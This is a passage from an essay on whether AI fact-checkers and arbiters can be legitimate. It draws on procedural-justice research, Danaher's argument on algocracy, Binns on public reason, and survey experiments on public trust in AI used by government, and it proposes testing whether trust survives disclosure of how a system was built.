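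Presenting both sides won broad approval in the later study, at least on questions about values, but treating all users alike is difficult. Amayuelas and colleagues asked 11 models to write for a policy, against it and neutrally, in 16 languages and on 14 topics, and measured where each neutral text fell between the model's own two extremes. After setting aside random differences in wording, they found that the language of the prompt explained about five times as much of the variation as the choice of model. Anna and a neighbour who asks the same chatbot in Spanish might get differently slanted accounts of climate policy. No language leaned the same way on every topic, so a company could not fix the problem with one correction per language. The researchers used only one translation of each prompt, so part of the effect may come from their choice of words.

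Offering people a choice of chatbots would produce balance if they consulted several, but liberals and conservatives could each end up using one that confirms what they already believe. When He and colleagues let them choose a fact-checker, most people in both groups picked the one on their own side.

Fisher and colleagues also tested which approximations models used in practice. GPT-4o presented several views in 99.3% of its answers to questions of political opinion, while DeepSeek's R1 took a side in about 21%. Companies have since replaced these models, but the test shows how defining a correct answer can involve a value choice. The researchers decided that a chatbot should give a direct answer on rights in the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights, so Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost marks for giving several views on 69% of these questions. Many people would agree that a chatbot doesn't need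 to present several views on the right not to be enslaved. But the Declaration also includes a right to join a trade union, and approval of labour unions is one of the 20 contested issues in the balanced approval study.

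## Judging whether perceived neutrality makes an arbiter legitimate

Suppose a social network lets an AI fact-checker hide any post about the minimum wage that it rates false. In a survey, 80% of Democrats and 80% of Republicans call the checker neutral and say it should have this power. The checker then has high perceived legitimacy, but it may still lack normative legitimacy, because the respondents could be wrong about how it works.

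The law sometimes draws the same distinction. Engel points out that Germany's constitution gives citizens a right to resist an illegitimate government. That right would mean little if popular belief were enough to make a government legitimate.

Suppose two neighbours both claim a strip of land and agree to toss a coin for it. The loser gives up the strip and they stay friends. If the coin was weighted, the toss still ended their quarrel, but the winner has no good claim to the land, and the loser would withdraw his agreement if he found out.

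Defenders of AI arbiters can argue that if each party distrusts every human checker, a machine that both parties accept could settle disputes that no partisan human could, and that the alternative may be no settlement at all. Critics can respond that people accept the machine because they wrongly believe nobody's values shaped its verdicts. Somebody at the company decided which sources it should rely on and how high its confidence score must be before it hides a post, but people who hold that belief have no reason to ask who made those choices.

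### Why people accept losing

The defenders' best evidence comes from research on procedural justice, which studies how people judge the way authorities make decisions. In *Governing amid Diversity* (1994), Tyler tested whether fair procedures make the US Congress seem more legitimate, even to people who dislike its decisions. In one experiment, 502 people in the San Francisco Bay Area imagined that Congress was considering federal aid for hospitals that allow abortions. Tyler varied whether the committee handling the question represented all points of view or mostly one side, whether it gave people a voice in its proceedings, and what it decided. In another experiment, 502 people considered special job training for disadvantaged African Americans.

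Fair procedures strengthened legitimacy, and Tyler found no sign that people's ideology, ethnicity or income changed what they considered a fair procedure. Liberals and conservatives who disagree about abortion may therefore still agree on what makes a hearing fair.

People also act on such judgments. MacCoun (2005), in *Voice, Control, and Belonging*, describes how New Jersey tried to reduce the number of trials in the 1980s by sending small car-accident claims to a quick, informal arbitration hearing. Private settlements fell from 92% to 45% of cases, because people preferred a hearing to a deal between lawyers. They said that telling their side of the story mattered more than winning or saving money. In a later study of federal courts, whether people accepted an arbitrator's award was more strongly associated with how fair they thought the procedure was (0.47 on a standardised scale) than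 with the size of the award (0.20).

The evidence on distant national institutions is less consistent. Tyler acknowledges that James Gibson found no link between how fair people thought the US Supreme Court's procedures were and whether they accepted its rulings, though Tyler and Kenneth Rasinski reanalysed the same data and disagreed. In an experiment by Jeffery Mondak, describing the court's procedures as fair or unfair did not change how legitimate participants thought the court was.

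This research is also hard to apply to machines. Tyler's fair committee included people from every side and could let others speak. An AI fact-checker that nobody can address offers neither representation nor a chance to speak, even if it has no opinions. *How Do the Courts Create Popular Legitimacy*, a study of public views of American courts, found that neutrality mattered less than whether people thought judges were trustworthy and cared about them. This suggests that a machine could convince people that it is impartial and still lack much of what makes them accept a judge.

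Some people may also accept an arbiter because they expect to win. Engel describes an experiment in which participants earned money, paid 30% of it in tax, and could give up a little more for a say in which of ten organisations received the tax. The more influence they could have, the more they paid. But most of them also believed, correctly, that other people would choose organisations they liked. Engel and his colleagues concluded that participants mainly wanted to steer the money, not to take part for its own sake. Anna and her neighbour could both welcome an AI fact-checker because each is sure the facts favour their side. Their acceptance would be better evidence of the fact-checker's legitimacy if it lasted after several rulings against each of them.

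### No career, party or bribe

A language model doesn't seek promotion, vote for a party or owe anyone a favour, as a human fact-checker might. In *The Threat of Algocracy*, Danaher discusses a similar argument by the legal scholar Tal Zarsky that replacing human discretion with automated decisions can protect minorities from officials' unconscious biases. Zarsky also suggests that some people in the majority dislike automation because they could count on a human official to favour them.

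Danaher does not fully endorse this, because programmers can build their own biases into a system when they translate a problem into code. The argument becomes weaker still if we ask about the company as well as the model:

| What might bias a human checker | Does the model have it? | Does the company have it? |
|---|---|---|
| A career | No | Its managers and engineers do |
| A party | No membership, but training can give it a slant | Its executives vote, donate and meet politicians |
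| A bribe | It cannot spend one | A government contract or a favourable law is worth money |
| Fear of dismissal | No | It can lose customers, investors and contracts |

A company with these interests won't necessarily slant its checker. If it wants customers from both parties, it has a good commercial reason to treat them equally. But it also has the same reason to look neutral, and it can profit from that even where it isn't neutral. President Trump's order on neutral models also gives a company that sells to the government a reason to care how officials define "neutral".

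Misconduct can also affect more verdicts when the arbiter is a chatbot. Somebody who can change its instructions can alter thousands of verdicts overnight, whereas bribing a reporter gets one favourable article. But outsiders can test a chatbot more easily than a reporter, by sending it the same claim about each party.

Danaher considers the objection that the real threat comes from the people who program such systems. He replies that this would be little comfort, because giving political authority to a small group of experts is also hard to justify. Engel similarly argues that the more legislators rely on commercial language models, the more of their power passes to private firms, nearly all of them in the United States or China. Outsiders do not know how far those two governments have influenced the models' design.

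A program has no career or party and cannot be bribed, but the same is not true of the organisation that decides how it behaves. People who trust the checker because they believe nobody with an interest in the outcome influenced it are mistaken.

### Why distrusted officials turn to numbers

Officials were using impersonal methods to answer suspicions of bias long before AI. The historian Theodore Porter described this in his 1995 book *Trust in Numbers* and restated the argument in *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity* (1996). He argues that experts use strict rules and figures mostly when others distrust them, rather than when they are powerful. Weaker professions have to show their calculations because they can't simply appeal to their own judgment, as a trusted elite can.

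In one of his examples, leading American accountants argued in the 1920s and 1930s that figures alone often mislead investors and that a professional should interpret them. Government regulators wanted standard categories because they feared investors would lose confidence in accounts that depended on judgment. The accountants largely lost, and had to set up their own standards board to stop the government from dictating everything.

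The US Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams and waterways, had a similar experience. A 1936 law allowed the Corps to build a flood-control project only if the expected benefits exceeded the costs. Electricity companies and railways, which did not want competition from public dams and canals, attacked the Corps's figures in Congress. To defend itself, the Corps had to spell out its methods in more and more detail.

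Calculation did not settle the most bitter dispute. Both the Corps and a rival agency, the Bureau of Reclamation, wanted to build a large dam on the Kings River in California. A presidential directive assigned the dam to the Corps if it would mainly prevent floods, and to the Bureau if it would mainly water farmland. Each agency calculated the benefits by its own method, and their results conflicted. Congress backed the Corps, President Roosevelt backed the Bureau, and the dispute lasted more than ten years. According to *In Numbers We Trust*, Jerome Ravetz's review of the book in *Issues in Science and Technology*, small and large farmers with competing interests manipulated these analyses.

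To prevent more fights of this kind, the government introduced uniform methods and brought in economists to apply them. Porter says the economists gained influence because people assumed they were only following rules, which he calls "a kind of power grounded in a presumption of impotence". A company with an AI fact-checker could gain power over what people read in the same way, by saying "our model decided" and so appearing not to use any power itself. Facebook similarly stressed its neutrality when it automated its Trending list.

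Critics use the term "math washing" for passing off a human choice as the neutral result of a calculation. The danger is greatest where people treat a machine as a scientific authority. *Truth from the machine* examines attempts to use AI in research on autism and homosexuality, and warns that AI can make biased ideas about identity look like facts of nature.

Defenders of numbers have good replies. Porter himself says that rules constrain people to some degree even when they leave plenty of room for judgment. After the government adopted uniform methods, an agency could still choose generous assumptions, but it could no longer invent its own way of counting. Ravetz thinks environmental risk assessment is stronger because everyone knows that values influence its calculations. On this view, math washing is wrong because it hides the choice, and a company could use the same model honestly if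 it published the choice.

The critics may also exaggerate how easily the people behind an algorithm avoid responsibility. In the experiments on blame, the public did not excuse a judge for following an algorithm, and people were angrier about a hiring algorithm's discrimination when they learned that a sexist company had programmed it. The company's role increased their anger only because they had been told about it.

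### The threat of algocracy

Even an honest company might be unable to explain its system. Danaher uses "algocracy" for a system of government in which algorithms structure how people can take part in decisions. He doesn't mean that computers seize power, and he accepts that such systems can bring great benefits, such as catching more tax evaders. His argument has three steps:

1. A legitimate procedure for making public decisions must let people take part in it and understand it.
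2. Growing reliance on algorithms leaves less room for both.
3. This reliance therefore threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

Danaher fears that citizens could come to know the purpose of public decisions but not how they were made. He compares this to an Amazon warehouse, where an algorithm assigns each item to any free shelf space, so a book may lie next to a frying pan. Workers understand that this saves space, but they can't find anything unless the algorithm directs them.

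Danaher argues that an authority with the power to coerce people must let them examine the factors it uses. Taxpayers, for example, would need to know more than that a tax agency's software picks out the likeliest evaders, though they wouldn't need to see every line of code. He sees three obstacles: companies and governments keep their systems secret, even programmers often can't say why a machine-learning system gave a particular answer, and most systems are built on top of other systems.

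It is debatable whether opacity is wrong in itself. *The root of algocratic illegitimacy* argues that it undermines legitimacy only because it leads to violations of people's rights and of officials' duties to the public. For example, if the network hides Anna's post and nobody can tell her why, she can't challenge the decision. By this reasoning, a system with opaque inner workings could still be acceptable if it gave her reasons she could check and dispute.

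Engel says that the human brain is at least as opaque as a language model, but that people have thousands of years of experience dealing with one another. We have learned to cross-examine witnesses and discount a salesman's praise, but have had only a few years to develop similar habits with chatbots.

### Reasons that both sides could accept

People can understand a decision and still reject it. If a bank's software refuses someone a loan and the bank explains exactly how the software works, the applicant may still reject the explanation, perhaps because he thinks it unfair to judge him by what similar people did. Always applying the bank's standards would make the explanation a formality, while always applying the applicant's would let anyone veto even the most accurate and careful system.

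Reuben Binns, who set out this dilemma in a 2018 article, looks for an answer in public reason, an idea developed by political philosophers such as John Rawls. People in a free society disagree deeply about religion and morality but have to live under common rules. Those rules should therefore rest on principles that all reasonable people could share, such as equal basic liberty. A Catholic may be sure that the Pope is right, but he can't expect an atheist to obey a law on the Pope's authority. Binns argues that anyone who uses an algorithm to make decisions about people should have to justify the algorithm and its value choices by such shared principles.

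For the AI fact-checker, the company would have to give reasons that both Anna and her neighbour could accept.

| Value choice | A reason both could accept | A reason one could reasonably reject |
|---|---|---|
| Which posts to check | The most widely read ones, because they can mislead the most people | Those that frighten workers away from asking for more pay |
| Which sources to believe | Those that publish their data and correct their mistakes | Those that the company's staff respect |
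| How sure to be before hiding a post | Very sure, because hiding it silences someone | Less sure for posts against an increase, because low-paid workers have suffered enough |
| How to treat "nobody who works full time should be poor" | Leave it alone, because evidence can't settle it | Rate it by what most philosophers think |

The reasons in the last column might persuade many people, and some may be true. But with each of them, the neighbour would have to live under a rule that makes sense only to someone who already shares the company's values.

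Public reason also limits which complaints are valid. Binns gives the example of a tenant whom landlords used to favour because of his religion. If new software stops favouring him, he can't object that his religion deserves special treatment. Likewise, if the checker hides more posts from Anna's side only because her side posts more falsehoods, she can't demand that it hide equal numbers from both sides. But if it hides more of them because it mistakes angry language for false claims, she has a complaint that her neighbour should accept too.

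Danaher's problem of opacity remains, but Binns thinks it is often manageable. People may care more about a system's goal than about how it reached a particular result. If the only reason a company can give for a decision is that a neural network produced it, we might conclude that the company has failed to justify the decision.

Binns does not say exactly which principles everyone shares, and philosophers disagree about that and about who counts as reasonable. Public reason also leaves some details open. Anna and her neighbour might agree that the checker should hide a post only when its confidence is very high, but disagree about whether the threshold should be 95% or 99%. Reasonable people could defend either figure, so somebody must have the authority to choose one.

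### Trust that survives knowledge

People may trust an arbiter because of a false belief about it, so we can test whether they would still trust it after learning how it was built. On this proposal, trust counts in the arbiter's favour only if it passes that test. People should learn who built the checker, who paid for it, which sources it prefers, how sure it must be before hiding a post, and how often it wrongly hides posts from each side. Those who still trusted it would then be making an informed judgement.

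The figures below are invented and show the share of people who say that a fact-checker should have the power to hide posts.

| | Before learning how it works | After |
|---|---|---|
| AI checker A | 80% | 72% |
| AI checker B | 80% | 35% |
| Panel of journalists | 50% | 40% |

The two AI checkers would rank equally in a survey without the explanation. With the explanation, B falls below the journalists, while A stays well ahead of them. The test should include journalists because people may also dislike what they learn about newsrooms. Researchers should report the results separately for each party and check that people understood the explanation.

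A checker would not be legitimate just because most people accepted it, even if they knew how it worked. A large majority could knowingly accept one that treats a small religious group unfairly, and that group would still be entitled to a reason it could accept. People might also reject a good checker because they overreact to a true but alarming detail.

Two experiments offer some evidence on informed trust. In 2023, Yotam Margalit and Shir Raviv followed more than 1,500 American workers on an online job platform. Either an algorithm or a named member of staff decided whether each worker got a $3 task or a less attractive $1 one, but everyone actually did the same work, reading eight expert comments and judging their tone. Some workers read mostly hopeful comments about AI, others mostly worrying ones, and the rest read about fashion. Several days later, the workers answered a seemingly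 unrelated survey about whether algorithms should replace humans in public decisions such as policing and food assistance.

Having an algorithm as a boss made workers less satisfied and less diligent, but it did not change their views on AI in government, even if the algorithm had denied them the better task. Hopeful comments about AI, however, raised support by 12 percentage points for letting it decide where to step up enforcement against illegal building, and worrying ones lowered support by 8, though views on parole hardly changed. People who had been sceptical of AI also became more favourable after reading about its benefits.

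King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* (2026) calls the comments the workers read "objective information". That description is too generous, because the comments included predictions and opinions, and seven of the eight pointed the same way. The experiment shows that a few paragraphs can shift people's views in either direction, which is encouraging for public education, but companies could also use this in their marketing. It doesn't show how people respond to a balanced account of a particular system.

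Of the workers who read the hopeful comments, 26% found the point about AI's accuracy most convincing, while only 7% chose the comment that AI may judge more consistently than humans, who can be emotional or tired. People's support for AI in government may therefore depend less on whether they see it as neutral than on whether they think it is accurate. At the time, only 15% of the workers were familiar with ChatGPT, and Republicans and Democrats held similar views on AI in government, so people may be harder to persuade now.

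In the other experiment, Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, asked 1,198 people in the UK to read about tax administration, welfare benefits and bail. In each case, participants read either that human officials did the work or that AI did it and brought benefits such as greater efficiency. Some of the AI descriptions added a paragraph about one of three risks:

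- Dependency means that the state loses the staff and skills it would need to do without the AI.
- Low contestability means that people can't effectively challenge its decisions.
- Low assessability means that people can't see how it reaches them.

The benefits alone raised trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71 points. But when a description also mentioned any of the three risks, trust fell below the level for human officials. People's sense of losing control rose even when they read only about the benefits:

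| Description | Sense of losing control (1–7) |
|---|---|
| Human officials | 4.14 |
| AI with benefits | 4.50 |
| AI with benefits and dependency | 5.43 |
| AI with benefits and low contestability | 5.36 |
| AI with benefits and low assessability | 5.43 |

Between 66% and 71% of people who read about a risk wanted the state to use less AI. Wuttke and colleagues warn of "failure by success", in which governments adopt AI because it works well and then lose public trust as people notice what they have given up.

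The extra trust that came from reading about AI's benefits disappeared when people read about these risks. But the test was harsh on AI, because nobody who read about human officials was told that they too can be secretive and hard to challenge. The risk paragraphs also described AI systems with serious faults, so people who lost trust may have been responding sensibly. The experiment doesn't show how people would react to a description of an AI system that explained its decisions and offered a real appeal.

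True information can mislead if someone selects it for effect. In their warnings, DiGiuseppe and Robison used accurate facts about Sam Altman but showed Republicans and Democrats different ones. A fair test would show both groups the same facts.

### What disclosure, appeal and choice can repair

Disclosure can correct the false belief that nobody made any choices. If the network publishes how certain the checker must be before a post is hidden, Anna and her neighbour can argue about that threshold instead of about whether the machine is biased. But disclosure doesn't improve a bad rule, and people who know exactly what the checker looks for can write falsehoods that slip past it. Engel adds that openness can damage trust in an institution that mostly does well, because its occasional mistakes become widely known.

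An appeal can correct individual mistakes. If the checker hides Anna's post because it misread a table of wages, a human reviewer can restore it. In *The Greatest Number*, an interview in Triple Canopy, Porter says that rules can leave room for professional discretion. But if both sides wanted a machine because they distrusted human judgment, an appeal to a human relies on that same judgment. Reviewers may also lack the time or knowledge to question the machine's decision. And if Anna objects to the rule itself, a reviewer who applies it correctly will reject her appeal.

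Appeals can also make people feel better without making decisions fairer. MacCoun warns that people's respect for fair procedures leaves them open to manipulation. A company could let everyone make their case, reply politely and never change a verdict. To guard against this, it could publish how often appeals succeed for each side and let outsiders examine a random sample of rejected appeals.

People who can choose among arbiters can leave one they distrust. But if Anna and her neighbour choose different checkers, their dispute may continue, so they would do better to choose together. Suppose they take a list of five checkers, read the same account of how each one works, and cross out two each. The remaining checker may be neither person's favourite, but both have agreed to it knowing how it works. Their agreement is far better evidence of legitimacy than a survey in which both call the checker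 neutral.

This works for two neighbours, but a state can't ask millions of people to agree on an arbiter one by one. If an AI sets the minimum wage for everyone, Anna can't choose a different system. The AI's authority has to come from a law that her representatives can change, which gives it some input legitimacy. The legislature must also be able to change that law in practice. If the state has dismissed everyone who knew how to set a minimum wage, it may no longer be able to switch the system off.
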